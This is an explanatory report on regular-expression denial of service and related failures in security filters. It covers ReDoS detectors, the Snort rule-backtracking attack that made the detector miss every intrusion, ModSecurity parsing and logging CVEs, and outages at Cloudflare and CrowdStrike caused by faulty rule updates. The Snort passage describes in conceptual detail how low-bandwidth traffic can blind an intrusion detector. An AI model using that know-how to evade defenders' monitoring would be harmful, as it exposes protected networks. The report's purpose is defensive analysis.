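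Dynamic detectors run the matcher on many texts and search for slow ones. Finding a slow text proves that the pattern is slow on that engine, but a failed search is only weak evidence that the pattern is safe, because it covers a tiny part of the possible texts. The search can also take a long time. Bhuiyan and colleagues cite a comparison in which ReScue, a dynamic detector, took 2,055 times as long as RXXR2, a static one.

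Many recent tools combine the two methods, as the 2018 package survey did. Static analysis finds suspicious patterns and texts that might trigger them, and the tool then tests the patterns by running those texts on a real engine. This removes most false alarms about the pattern, but it doesn't show whether the program ever applies it to untrusted input. Doyensec (2021), the security company behind the Regexploit detector, advises checking this by hand and considers a slow pattern unlikely to be a security issue if untrusted input can't reach it.

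### Does the slow text reach the pattern?

A newer tool, PufferDoS, automates part of that check. It is designed to find texts that a pattern is slow to process, then analyze the surrounding program to see whether such a text would reach the pattern intact (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026, *PUFFERDOS*). One example is a library for coloring source code that has more than 300 million downloads a month. An older method produced a 500,000-character text that took the library's pattern about ten seconds to process when the pattern was tested alone. But the library cuts its input to 1,000 characters before using the pattern, so the full text would never reach it. PufferDoS found a text that worked within that limit.

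The researchers compared PufferDoS with RENGAR, a leading earlier tool, on 17,962 patterns already known to be vulnerable. They measured how long each tool's text had to be to delay Python's standard engine by a given time. On average, RENGAR's texts had to be 97 times longer for a delay of a tenth of a second, and almost 3,900 times longer for ten seconds. Extreme cases inflate these averages, and for most patterns the ratio was only about three. In a sample of 300 patterns examined by hand, PufferDoS needed a shorter text for 183, a similar length for 108 and a longer text for nine.

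They also tried to reproduce 31 published vulnerabilities, counting a success if less than 100 kilobytes of text caused a delay of more than ten seconds. PufferDoS succeeded with 30 and RENGAR with 24. The demonstrations in the original vulnerability reports succeeded with 28 and failed with the other three, mainly because some needed too much text. Some attacks can't send even 100 kilobytes, because common web servers accept only about 8 kilobytes of headers, the part of a request that describes the rest, although the body can be much longer.

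The most informative test covered 12 widely used Python projects, including the numerical library NumPy and LangChain, a toolkit for applications built on language models. Detectors had flagged 95 patterns in them:

| Outcome | Patterns |
|---|---|
| PufferDoS triggered the slow matching | 59 |
| Outside text can't reach the pattern | 21 |
| Another protection in the program prevents the slowdown | 9 |
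| Too complex for the tool to settle | 6 |

RENGAR, with a more conventional program analysis added, triggered only 34. Nearly a third of the flagged patterns were false alarms. Five of NumPy's, for example, were only used on version information from the computer's own processor. But well over half were real, meaning that text given to the library could reach them, and developers had confirmed 21 of these by the time of submission. Twelve projects are too few to give a rate for Python software as a whole. Most of them are also libraries, so whether a stranger can supply the text depends on the application that uses them.

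### Do these reports matter?

Many maintainers think most ReDoS reports don't describe a real threat. Bhuiyan and colleagues collected comments from the issue trackers of open-source projects. One commenter wrote that D3, a library for drawing charts, almost never handles user input, so the reports are "generally a huge waste of time." Another wrote that to trigger a slow pattern in npm's command-line tool, "you'd have to be attacking yourself." A maintainer of create-react-app, which developers use to set up new projects, wrote that slow patterns can never be a real vulnerability in a tool that runs only during development. In a discussion about Python, a commenter pointed out that anyone able to supply the slow text could also supply a package that runs any code they liked, so a fix would mainly stop warnings from automated checkers.

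Several public records support these complaints. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* includes a 2024 entry for a component of ESLint, a tool that checks code for mistakes. The demonstration in that entry uses a text of a million characters. A GCVE entry for Apache Traffic Control, which directs users to nearby servers, concerns patterns that only people with access to its management interface can set. A 2026 flaw in minimatch, a library that matches file names, has a severity score of 7.5 in GitLab's *Advisory Database*, but according to OSV's *GHSA-7r86-cg39-jmmj* it affects only applications where an attacker can influence the pattern.

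Developers spend time responding to ReDoS reports even when the reports turn out not to matter. Dependabot, GitHub's automatic updating tool, often proposes a new version of a package when someone reports a vulnerability in the old one. Bhuiyan and colleagues found 1.03 million of these proposals that mentioned ReDoS between June 2020 and January 2025. Developers accepted about 52% of them, a lower share than for other security updates.

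Severity scores give maintainers little help in choosing which reports to take seriously. Bhuiyan and colleagues built small web applications around ten vulnerable libraries and sent each one a ten-second burst of slow requests. They then measured how long ordinary users had to wait on average. These are five of the results:

| Library | Severity score | Wait with 25-character attack texts | Wait with 5,000-character attack texts |
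|---|---|---|---|
| charset | 7.5 | 130 ms | 135 ms |
| lodash | 5.3 | 113 ms | 127 ms |
| cookiejar | 5.3 | 122 ms | 848 ms |
| semver | 5.3 | 111 ms | 1,798 ms |
| Django (truncating text) | 5.9 | 113 ms | 2,616 ms |

The library with the highest score of the five had almost no effect on the average wait, and lodash and semver behaved very differently despite having the same score. A text of only 25 characters shut down the server running celo, a library outside this table with a score of 5.9.

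The scores are crude partly because a typical ReDoS flaw affects only availability, and the scoring system has just two levels for that damage, low and high. If anyone can reach the flaw over a network without special conditions, "low" gives a score of 5.3 and "high" gives 7.5. The security company Checkmarx changed its rating of a flaw in the file-matching library micromatch from high to low, according to the US government's record of the flaw, NVD's *CVE-2024-4067* (2024). Neither rating depends on how a particular application uses the library.

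Researchers have also contributed to the confusion. Only seven of the 35 papers in Bhuiyan and colleagues' review considered whether an attacker could reach the pattern in a complete application, and only one measured how an attack would affect ordinary users. Most assumed that an attacker could send very long texts as often as they liked. Scanners based on this research report slow patterns to developers without checking whether an attacker can reach them.

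Some reports do describe a clear danger. The JavaScript library joi checks whether data from users has the right form, so it is meant to read untrusted text. According to a September 2026 GCVE entry, one of its date checks took about 1.4 seconds on 64 kilobytes of digits and about 22 seconds on 256 kilobytes. Four times the text took about sixteen times as long, as expected from a quadratic pattern. If an application used this check without first limiting the length of the text, a stranger could stall it with one request.

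Bhuiyan and colleagues knew of no public description of a denial-of-service attack that used ReDoS, and the outages at Stack Overflow and Cloudflare were accidents. Crosby proposed the method publicly in 2003, so the apparent lack of attacks is some evidence that attackers rarely use it. The evidence is weak because victims may keep quiet about an attack or mistake it for ordinary overload. The accidents also show that a slow pattern can take down a large service without an attacker.

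GitHub's *What is ReDoS, and how do you fix it?* calls some cases very serious, particularly when an untrusted outsider can disable a server, but describes most as merely "annoying." The available evidence fits this middle view better than treating every slow pattern as a vulnerability or dismissing them all. Whether a pattern is dangerous depends mainly on who can send text to it, how much they can send and what else stops working during the delay.

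### Why filters are more exposed than other software

By these standards, a filter is one of the worst places for a slow pattern. Its purpose is to read hostile text, so no one has to investigate whether such text can reach it, as they would for a chart library. It often reads that text before the sender has logged in and before the application can apply its own length limits.

Bhuiyan and colleagues also criticize earlier studies for ignoring the firewalls, intrusion detection systems and request limits that would hinder an attacker. Their criticism is a good reason to doubt some reports about ordinary applications, but it is much less reassuring when the target is the firewall or intrusion detection system itself, which may have no other defense in front of it.

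Filters also tend to use many patterns, and a single slow one can cause trouble. If 1% of patterns are slow, as in the 2018 survey, a random set of 200 has about an 87% chance of containing at least one. This figure is only an illustration, because real rule sets are not random samples and a filter may apply only some of its rules to a given text. Still, the owner of a large rule set has many patterns to check, and an attacker can choose among them.

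Simple limits on input length and matching time also work less well in a filter. An application can reject a 10,000-character email address because no real address is that long, but a filter in front of a service that accepts long documents has to accept long texts too. If it inspects only the beginning, the rest goes unchecked. An ordinary program can abandon a slow match and return an error, but a filter that abandons one must still either allow or block the text.

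## How have firewalls and intrusion detectors been slowed or crashed by the traffic they inspect?

In published tests, people who could only send traffic made a widely used intrusion detector miss every intrusion, and froze a web server by overloading its firewall. Some of these failures came from slow patterns, and others came from the way a filter combines its conditions or from the code that reads, transforms and logs a request.

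### Backtracking between the conditions of a rule

Backtracking can also happen outside the pattern matcher. In *Backtracking Algorithmic Complexity Attacks Against a NIDS* (2006), Smith, Estan and Jha found it in the way Snort evaluated its rules. A Snort rule lists conditions that a packet must meet. A condition may search for fixed text or apply a pattern, and it may search the whole packet or start where the previous condition matched.

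The paper's invented example has five conditions. The packet must contain `fmt=`, followed immediately by `mp3` or `ogg`. It must also contain `player=`, with `.exe` or `.com` somewhere after it and `overflow` somewhere after that. If `player=` occurs several times, any occurrence could lead to a complete match, so Snort tries one, checks the remaining conditions, and goes back for the next occurrence if they fail.

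Suppose `fmt=mp3`, `player=` and `.exe` each occur three times, and `overflow` never does. Snort searches once for `fmt=` and checks for `mp3` or `ogg` after each of the three matches. All three checks succeed, so it searches for `player=` three times. Each of those searches finds three matches, so Snort searches for `.exe` nine times. Each of those nine searches also finds three matches, so it searches for `overflow` 27 times. The total is 1 + 3 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 43 evaluations. Each condition is quick to check on its own, so a detector that examined the patterns one at a time would not flag this rule.

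If *k* conditions can each match in many places, the work can grow as *n*^*k* for a packet of length *n*. Snort also joins packets from the same connection before inspecting them, which makes *n* larger. Joining two packets doubles *n*, so with four such conditions the work grows by a factor of 2^4, or 16. Smith and colleagues measured almost exactly that increase for one email rule.

They tested Snort 2.4.3 with 3,812 rules on a 2 GHz Pentium 4 computer. About 8% of the rules were vulnerable to some degree. Traffic recorded on a university network took an average of 20.6 seconds to process per gigabyte, and the researchers compared this with packets designed to exploit particular rules:

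| Traffic that the rule inspects | Slowdown in the original Snort | Slowdown after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft SQL database | 884 times | 6.8 times |
| Email retrieval (IMAP) | 4,329 times | 4.5 times |
| Chat (IRC) | 94,993 times | 4.3 times |
| Oracle database | 301,979 times | 8.5 times |
| Email delivery (SMTP) | 1,501,644 times | 6.1 times |

The largest figure is partly due to the choice of baseline. Ordinary email-delivery traffic takes longer to inspect than average traffic, and the slowdown relative to ordinary email traffic was about 233,000 times.

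### What Snort missed

The researchers then ran Snort on a live test network with a mail server, a web server and 10 megabits a second of background traffic. Over five minutes, they attempted 300 intrusions using a Nimda worm exploit that Snort normally recognizes. Meanwhile, the attacking computer also sent packets designed to slow Snort down.

| Packets sent to slow Snort | Bandwidth needed | Intrusions detected, out of 300 |
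|---|---|---|
| None | none | 300 |
| Two every 60 seconds | 0.4 kb/s | about 220 |
| Two every 15 seconds | 1.6 kb/s | 6 |
| One every 5 seconds | 2.4 kb/s | 4 |
| One every 3 seconds | 4.0 kb/s | 0 |
| Twenty at the start | 0.8 kb/s | 0 |

Even the highest of these rates is a quarter of the lowest rate in the earlier experiments on Bro. An operator would have had little warning, because the only signs of trouble were heavy processor use and an occasional port-scan alert from Snort. A faster computer would shorten each delay, but an attacker using so little bandwidth could easily send more packets to compensate.

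The severity score for this flaw didn't reflect the missed intrusions. The CVE entry, as reproduced by the security company Intruder, describes a "detection outage" but has a score of only 5 out of 10 under the scoring system of the time. The score is based on a partial loss of availability and no harm to secrecy or correctness, although an undetected intruder may damage both.

### Remembering which attempts have failed

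Smith and colleagues fixed Snort with memoization, which stores the results of earlier work to avoid repeating it. Whether the rest of a rule can match depends only on the packet, the next condition and the position where the search for that condition begins. The modified Snort therefore recorded each combination of condition and starting position it had tried, and skipped any it reached again, since the earlier attempt must have failed. Thompson's method avoids repeated work in a similar way.

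In the example with three copies of each text, memoization reduces the 43 evaluations to 13. The search for `player=` covers the whole packet regardless of where `mp3` was found, so Snort can treat the conditions before that search and those from it onward as separate groups and never backtrack from one into the other. This leaves nine evaluations. Snort can also skip repeating a search from a later position if the same search from an earlier one has failed to produce a match, because the later search can only find places already tried. This leaves five evaluations, one for each condition.

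With the full repair, attack packets took no more than ten times the average processing time in every case tested. When the researchers repeated the two live tests in which Snort had missed every intrusion, it detected all 300. Memory use rose by less than 0.1%. The rules still matched the same packets, whereas abandoning slow work leaves gaps in detection. Snort's developers adopted the repair, and Gentoo's *GLSA 200702-03* (2007), a security notice from a Linux distribution, told users to upgrade because there was no known workaround.

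Memoization limits the work for one rule to roughly the number of conditions times *n*², but only if each condition takes time at most proportional to the packet's length. A pattern that backtracks internally can take longer. The slow patterns that Liu and colleagues found in Snort 2 twenty years later do this, so memoizing the results of whole conditions would not be enough to fix them. *Robust and Fast Pattern Matching for Intrusion Detection* (2010) had already shown that a single rule could slow a backtracking detector to nearly one packet a second.

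### Five reports about ModSecurity's rules

ModSecurity is an open-source engine for web application firewalls. It needs a set of rules that define what it looks for, such as the OWASP Core Rule Set, which is public and maintained by volunteers. The engine and the rules have different maintainers, who have sometimes disagreed about which of them should fix a problem.

In April 2019 the researcher Somdev Sangwan reported five ReDoS vulnerabilities in the OWASP ModSecurity Core Rule Set, each with its own CVE number. The maintainers were not surprised. According to the project's *Regular Expression DoS weaknesses in CRS* (2019), most of the roughly 200 rules used regular expressions, and many were 10 or 15 years old, written before any current member joined.

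Four of the five reports turned out not to describe a working attack on ModSecurity. A member of the project explained in an email to Debian (The Mail Archive, 2019) that Sangwan had extracted the patterns and tested them outside the firewall. Sanders, Hop and Folini (2019) wrote in *Announcement* that those tests left out the engine's protections and the changes it makes to text before matching.

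The remaining flaw, CVE-2019-11387, was real but affected few configurations. It required ModSecurity 3 and a "paranoia level" of at least 2. This setting controls how many of the stricter rules are active, and its default is 1, so default installations were safe. However, a security-conscious operator might well have chosen both the newer engine and stricter inspection. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-11387* (2019), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's catalogue, gives the flaw a score of 5.3.

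The maintainers planned to ask for the other four CVE entries to be withdrawn, but at least one remains in the catalogue. OSV's *CVE-2019-11388* (2019) lists a score of 5.3, the same as the real flaw's, and notes that the maintainers dispute the vulnerability.

Fixing the real flaw took about two months because the new pattern had to catch the same attacks as the old one. The email to Debian warned that a careless fix could create new ways past the firewall, which would be worse than slow matching. It added that the four failed reports did not prove the other rules safe, since some patterns were several thousand characters long.

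### What the matching limits count

ModSecurity 2 had some protection against slow patterns because it limited the work done by PCRE, the backtracking library that runs its patterns. The library's matching function calls itself at each point it may have to backtrack to. A program using the library can limit the number of these calls during a match and, separately, how deeply they are nested.

The limit on total calls mainly restricts time, and the limit on nesting restricts memory. Each nested call uses roughly 500 bytes, so 16,000 of them need about 8 megabytes, a common limit on stack size. When a match exceeds either limit, the library stops and returns an error code distinct from its "no match" result.

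PCRE's own defaults are too high to offer much protection. The default limit on total calls in its successor, PCRE2, is ten million. An older edition of ModSecurity's *Reference Manual* gives the firewall's default as 1,500 for each limit, which stops a runaway match thousands of times sooner.

When a match exceeds a limit, ModSecurity writes "PCRE limits exceeded" in the error log. According to its changelog, it also sets the variable `TX:MSC_PCRE_LIMITS_EXCEEDED`, which other rules can read. Setting the variable does not block the request. *What are PCRE limits*, a question-and-answer page, quotes a configuration rule that refuses any request for which ModSecurity has recorded this kind of internal error. An operator without such a rule may be treating an unfinished match as a pass.

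Harmless traffic can exceed the limits too. FirstWave's *Apache and ModSecurity* (2020) describes an administrator whose log showed several of these errors for any page requested from a web application. One came from a rule that checks the server's responses for leaked database information. The administrator raised both limits to 250,000, and the warnings stopped. The rules could now finish, but a hostile text could also make them do about 167 times as much work as under the old default. Cisco's *Regular expression limits overrides for intrusion rules* says that raising the limits in the company's own intrusion detector may improve security but may also slow the system considerably.

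ModSecurity 3, a complete rewrite, initially had no setting for these limits because its developers worried that changing them would affect every other use of patterns on the same web server. Operators had to recompile the program to change them. The Core Rule Set maintainers gave this as one reason for not yet fully endorsing the new engine. The limits became adjustable in version 3.0.10, according to LevelBlue's *Announcing ModSecurity version 3.0.10*. LevelBlue, a security company, now hosts the announcements of Trustwave, which maintained the engine at the time.

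### Thousands of quick matches

In 2020 a dispute arose over a weakness in ModSecurity 3 that did not depend on a slow pattern. ModSecurity 2 stopped at a pattern's first match, while ModSecurity 3 went on to find every match in the text. If a rule was set to capture its matches, the engine also stored each one in its own variable. A rule that matched any single digit would therefore match fifteen times in a fifteen-digit number, even though the first match was enough to block the request.

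OWASP ModSecurity Core Rule Set (2020) considered 58 of its default rules, about a third, vulnerable and had working attacks for three of them. In its demonstration, a script sending requests of about 700 kilobytes made an eight-core server unresponsive within seconds, though the server recovered fairly quickly once the requests stopped. The project gave the flaw, CVE-2020-15598, a severity score of 7.5.

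Trustwave argued in LevelBlue's *ModSecurity Regular Expressions and Disputed CVE-2020-15598* that this was not a vulnerability, because the engine was doing what the rules specified. The text in the original report contained more than 65,000 matches, and finding them all took time. It added that some rule authors had a legitimate use for every match, and that the Core Rule Set could rewrite its rules to stop after one. Trustwave had already decided to restore the old behavior to improve performance, but it refused to issue an urgent security release.

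The Core Rule Set maintainers replied that rewriting up to 60 patterns would be wasted effort, since the engine's code had already changed back. They published their own patch, which Debian and the NGINX web server's team adopted.

The maintainers had a stronger case for calling this a vulnerability than Trustwave had for denying it. Trustwave was right that the engine had not malfunctioned, but a filter's availability depends on how much work outsiders can make it do, and here they could use rules that were on by default to stop the server. Trustwave had also introduced the change without documenting it, so rule authors had no reason to guard against it. Limiting the steps in each match would not have solved the problem, because each match was short.

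### Parsing, transforming and logging

A web firewall has to do a lot of work on a request before it can apply a pattern. Many requests carry data in JSON, a text format in which objects can be nested inside one another to any depth. The firewall ModSecurity parses this structure to find the values its rules should inspect.

According to NVD's *CVE-2021-42717*, a request of only 300 kilobytes with objects nested tens of thousands deep could occupy one of the NGINX server's few worker processes for minutes and use almost all of the machine's processor time. The flaw affected versions 2.8.0 to 2.9.4 of the older engine and 3.0.0 to 3.0.5 of the newer one. OSV's *CVE-2021-42717* (2021) gives it a score of 7.5.

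LevelBlue's *ModSecurity DoS Vulnerability in JSON Parsing (CVE-2021-42717)* explains that ModSecurity usually turns on its JSON parser when a request header marks the content as JSON. The sender sets that header, so the firewall could be at risk even if the application behind it never used JSON. According to *ModSecurity DoS vulnerability (CVE-2021-42717)*, a post on Loadbalancer.org, the developers fixed the flaw by limiting nesting depth.

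After parsing, ModSecurity often transforms the text so that an attacker can't hide an attack with unusual spacing or encoding. In 2023 its developers fixed four of these transformations, including one that removes whitespace, because certain texts made them very slow. In this flaw, CVE-2023-38285, the delay again arises before any pattern runs.

Logging can also exhaust a firewall. Requests may contain passwords or card numbers, so ModSecurity has actions that hide sensitive values before they reach the log. Two of these actions had flaws that became public in 2025:

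| | CVE-2025-47947 | CVE-2025-48866 |
|---|---|---|
| Action | `sanitiseMatchedBytes`, which hides the part of a value that a rule matched | `sanitiseArg`, which hides a named argument |
| Needed for an attack | A rule using the action, and a request containing JSON | A rule using the action |
| Severity score | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Fixed in version | 2.9.9 | 2.9.10 |

According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-48866* (2025), an attacker could make `sanitiseArg` add an excessive number of arguments, which are named values in a request, such as form fields. The recommended workaround for operators who can't upgrade is to avoid rules that use `sanitiseArg`. OSV's *CVE-2025-47947* (2025) lists no workaround for the related flaw.

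Red Hat's *CVE-2025-48866* explains that the excess arguments use up memory and can crash the web server when it reaches its memory limit. Red Hat scores the flaw at 5.9 instead of 7.5 because it considers an attack harder to carry out, and adds that default configurations are not affected. But its statement names `sanitiseMatchedBytes` as the necessary action, apparently confusing the two flaws, so an operator who relied on it might check their rules for the wrong action.

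The code behind `sanitiseArg` had been vulnerable for a long time. OSV's *CVE-2025-48866* (2025) lists affected versions as far back as 2.7.2, and Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-48866* (2025) lists fixes for Ubuntu releases dating back to 2014. For years, therefore, a site that added a rule to protect its users' passwords could have made its firewall easier to disable.

Some inputs crash the filter outright. LevelBlue's *Announcing ModSecurity version 3.0.9* describes CVE-2023-28882, a programming error that could crash a worker process on certain inputs under certain configurations. According to the announcement, a serious outage is likely only if many such requests arrive quickly, probably because a web server normally starts a new worker when one crashes.

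### Why one limit is rarely enough

Apart from the crash, these failures occurred because the filters did not adequately limit the work or memory that a single request or packet could use. Filters have limits, but each one usually covers a single quantity, and an attacker can increase a different one.

The simplest precaution is to limit the size of a request. According to the older ModSecurity manual, the default maximum for a request body, not counting uploaded files, is 1 megabyte, and most applications could reduce this to 128 kilobytes or less. The 300-kilobyte JSON request would have been within the default limit but over the stricter one. Even a small request can be slow to inspect if its structure is unusual, so the developers also needed a limit on nesting depth.

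The recommended configuration file for ModSecurity 3 included this size limit, but the engine ignored it until version 3.0.7, according to LevelBlue's *Announcing ModSecurity version 3.0.7*. An operator who checked only that file would have thought the limit was working.

Limiting the number of arguments did not fully protect the logging actions either. Version 2.9.7 introduced a default limit of 1,000 arguments per request, according to LevelBlue's notes for that release, but both of the 2025 flaws affected versions 2.9.7 and 2.9.8. The memory these actions used therefore apparently depended on more than the number of arguments.

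The matching limits have a similar gap, because they apply to each match separately. If 150 rules each check 100 arguments, the firewall performs 15,000 matches for one request. Even if every match stays within a limit of 1,500 calls, the request could require 22.5 million calls, more than twice what PCRE2 allows a single match by default.

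## What happens when a filter's own rule update is faulty?

A bad rule can directly disable a filter on every machine that receives the rule, whereas a hostile request works only if the filter that reads it has a weakness. The best public evidence comes from four accidents, three at Cloudflare and one at the security company CrowdStrike. In each case, the company sent out a faulty change through its normal channels. No attacker was involved, although Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected an attack in two of the cases.

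These accidents did so much damage partly because of where the filters run. Cloudflare's servers filter requests for its customers' websites before passing them on, so a site can become unreachable when the filter fails. CrowdStrike's filter runs inside its customers' computers and can crash them.

### Cloudflare, July 2019: a rule that was only on trial

The rule behind the 2019 outage contained the pattern whose backtracking an earlier section traced step by step. Its purpose was to detect cross-site scripting, an attack that plants hostile code in a web page, but it wasn't supposed to block anything yet. Cloudflare released it in "simulate" mode, which applies a rule to real traffic without blocking any, so that engineers can count its mistakes first. A simulated rule still has to run, and this one used up nearly all the processor time on the machines that handled web traffic. Graham-Cumming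 gives the sequence of events:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:31 | An engineer merges the change after a colleague's approval |
| 13:37 | The automatic tests pass |
| 13:42 | The rule goes out worldwide |
| 13:45 | The first alert arrives |
| 14:00 | Engineers identify the firewall as the cause and rule out an attack |
| 14:02 | They propose switching off the firewall everywhere |
| 14:07 | A team member switches it off |
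| 14:09 | Traffic and processor use return to normal |
| 14:52 | Cloudflare turns the repaired firewall back on |

The outage lasted 27 minutes, and at one point Cloudflare had lost about 80% of its traffic. Recovery took longer partly because the company relied on its own products. Staff normally logged in to the internal control panel through a Cloudflare service that was down, and they had little practice with the emergency route around it. Some had also lost access because a security feature disabled accounts that rarely used the panel.

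The faulty rule had blocked legitimate visitors. Switching off the firewall as an emergency repair restored their access but left the websites without its protection against attackers for 45 minutes, although Cloudflare's other defenses kept running.

The firewall had once had a protection against excessive processor use that could have helped prevent the outage, but Cloudflare had removed it by mistake some weeks earlier, while rewriting the firewall to use less processor time. The automatic tests sent the firewall a huge collection of requests and checked that it blocked the bad ones and allowed the good ones, but they did not check for runaway processor use. Timing the tests would not have revealed the problem either, because according to the logs they took no longer than usual with the new rule. Apparently none of the test requests made the pattern backtrack very much.

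Afterwards, Cloudflare restored the missing protection and inspected all 3,868 of its managed firewall rules by hand for similar patterns. It also planned to measure every rule's performance during testing and to replace the backtracking engine.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024: twenty values for twenty-one fields

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that monitors a computer for signs of attack. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can detect programs starting and files changing. An invalid memory access there can crash the whole computer.

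The sensor receives new code in program updates and new detection rules in "Rapid Response Content" updates. The rules are data, which a pattern-matching engine in the sensor interprets. Each rule fills in a template that is part of the sensor's code. The template fixes which fields the rule can examine, and the rule gives a condition for each field.

In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a template for detecting attacks that misuse the channels programs on the same computer use to communicate. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the template's definition listed 21 fields, but the sensor code that gathered the data supplied only 20 values. This caused no problem as long as every rule had a wildcard in the last field, because a wildcard accepts anything and the sensor didn't need to look at the missing value.

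On July 19 CrowdStrike released two more rules based on this template, and one had a real condition in field 21. The next time Windows reported an event of the relevant kind, the sensor tried to read the 21st value from a list of 20. It took whatever came next in memory, treated that as the address of some text and tried to read from that address. The address was invalid, so Windows crashed.

Several checks could have caught the mismatch. The Content Validator examined every new rule before release, but it found nothing wrong because it compared the rule with the template's definition, which specified 21 values. The 12 automated test cases all used a wildcard in the last field. A stress test in March used a rule that would match any possible value, which helped create a heavy load but could not expose a missing value. The sensor did not check the length of the list before reading from it.

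The earlier releases also created false confidence. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that four rules based on the template were released in March and April and worked as expected. CrowdStrike released the July rules partly because of that record and partly because it trusted the validator. But none of the four earlier rules had made the sensor read field 21, so their success was no evidence of how a rule that did would behave.

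CrowdStrike released the faulty rules at 04:09 UTC and withdrew them 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices. This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to businesses that run critical services.

Withdrawing the update protected only the computers that had not yet received it. Cloudflare had repaired its own servers within minutes once it reached the right switch. CrowdStrike's sensor, however, was on other people's machines and started early in the boot process, and a crashed computer can't reliably download a correction. Microsoft published manual repair instructions and assigned hundreds of engineers to help customers. About 99% of the usual number of Windows sensors were online again by July 29, ten days after the release.

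### Cloudflare, November 2025: a file with too many features

Cloudflare's Bot Management scores each request by how likely it is to come from an automated program, and customers can use the score to block bots. A machine-learning model calculates the score from features, which are individual traits of the request. Every five minutes, Cloudflare rebuilds the file that lists these features and sends it to its whole network, so that the model can keep up with new kinds of bots.

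*Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) traces the failure to a change in database permissions that morning. The program that built the file queried the database for a table's columns without specifying which database the table was in. Before the change, the program had access to only one set of columns. Afterwards it also had access to the underlying copy of the table, so it received duplicate columns and wrote them into the file as extra features.

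The software that reads the file reserves memory for features in advance, so it had a limit of 200. The model was using only about 60, but the new file exceeded the limit. Prince says the file doubled in size, which would bring 60 features to only about 120, so the published figures don't fully explain how it passed 200.

Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old proxy to a new one. Both received the file, and they failed differently:

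- The new proxy's code assumed that loading the file would always succeed. When it didn't, the proxy stopped with an error, and visitors saw an error page instead of the website.
- The old proxy kept working but gave all traffic a bot score of zero. Customers who used the score to block bots therefore turned away large numbers of real visitors, while customers who didn't use it noticed nothing.

The outage also affected other Cloudflare products. Most people who tried to log in through Access, which controls who can reach a company's internal applications, got an error page, and none of them reached the application without logging in. The email filter kept delivering messages but temporarily lost a source of information about senders, so it detected spam less accurately. Many customers couldn't log in to change their Cloudflare settings because the login page used Cloudflare's own bot check,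 which was also down.

The cause was hard to find because the failure came and went. Cloudflare was applying the permission change to its database gradually, so the file could be good or bad depending on which part of the database answered the query. The network could recover or fail again every five minutes. Cloudflare's status page also went down, by coincidence, although another company hosted it. Engineers suspected a very large attack and spent much of the first two hours on symptoms in other services.

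Cloudflare stopped the bad files at 14:24 and had a good one in place everywhere by 14:30. Prince's text puts the start at 11:20 and his timeline puts it at 11:28, so the main disruption lasted about three hours. *Code Orange* (2025), Cloudflare's plan for preventing further outages, gives about two hours and ten minutes, which doesn't fit either starting time. The remaining services recovered by 17:06.

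### Cloudflare, December 2025: switching off a test rule

The third Cloudflare accident began with an attempt to protect customers from a critical vulnerability that researchers had disclosed in React, a popular framework for building websites. Cloudflare wanted its firewall to inspect more of each request. According to Cloudflare (2025), it began gradually rolling out an increase in the amount of data the firewall could hold for analysis, from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte.

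An internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the larger size. Engineers didn't need the tool at the time, so they turned it off through a different system, which sends changes to every server within seconds. The change went out at 08:47 UTC on December 5, and by 08:48 requests were failing across the network.

Most firewall rules have an action such as "block" or "log." The test tool relied on a rule with the action "execute," which makes the firewall run another set of rules. To turn the tool off, engineers used a kill switch, a mechanism for quickly disabling a faulty rule. They had used the switch successfully in earlier incidents, but never on an "execute" rule. The firewall correctly skipped the test rules, but when its code compiled the overall result, it tried to read the skipped rules' results, which did not exist, and stopped with an error.

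The bug had been in the code for many years. It affected only customers still on the old proxy who used Cloudflare's managed rules, but they accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's HTTP traffic. Nearly all requests to their sites failed until engineers reversed the change, about 25 minutes after it went out. The new proxy, which had done worse in November, didn't have this bug. It is written in Rust, a programming language with strict checks on missing values.

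*Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), a post on the reliability blog Surfing Complexity, observes that a feature meant to improve the system's reliability triggered the failure. The post still strongly supports kill switches, since engineers need ways to change a system's behavior when something unexpected happens, but each one adds complexity, which creates new ways to fail. Simulate mode played a similar role in the 2019 outage, as did the limit on features in the November outage.

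The post also warns against reading much into two outages within three weeks. If twelve accidents fall at random over a year, the chance of exactly one in each month is only about 1 in 18,600, so clusters are normal. That is a fair warning about judging whether Cloudflare had become less reliable, but both outages involved a change that reached the whole network almost at once.

### Where each update failed

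The four updates failed at different points in the filter's work:

| Accident | Faulty change | Point of failure | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, July 2019 | A rule with a slow pattern | Matching | Worldwide outage of 27 minutes |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | A rule that used a missing value | Matching | Crashes on about 8.5 million computers |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | An oversized data file | Loading | About three hours of errors and wrongful blocking |
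| Cloudflare, December 2025 | A test rule switched off | Processing the results | Errors for 28% of HTTP traffic for 25 minutes |

The point at which an update fails determines which test would have revealed the problem. Loading the November file on a single server running the new proxy would have exposed the fault. The 2019 rule and the CrowdStrike rule both loaded successfully and failed only when they processed real data, so a test had to run them on suitable input. In its preliminary review, CrowdStrike described the crash as happening when the sensor received and loaded the rule, but it later reported that the crash came with the next relevant event.

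Even thorough testing of new rules could easily have missed the December failure, because Cloudflare was removing a rule. Removing a rule also changes what the filter's code does, but engineers may take less care over it because it seems to return the system to a simpler state.

### Why rules travelled faster than code

Both companies released new code cautiously. In 2019 Cloudflare sent new software to a location that only its employees used, then to one that served a few non-paying customers, then to three test locations with a mixture of customers, and finally to the rest of the world. This could take hours or days. CrowdStrike tried new sensor versions on its own computers and then on those of early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind.

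Rules skipped these stages. Cloudflare's distribution system usually delivered a change to all of the company's machines worldwide in less than 2.3 seconds, and its procedures allowed even a routine firewall rule to go everywhere immediately. The company had handled 476 changes to its managed firewall rules in the previous 60 days. CrowdStrike's customers could delay new versions of the sensor but had no comparable control over rules. A customer that stayed a version behind would still have received the faulty rule if its version had the new template.

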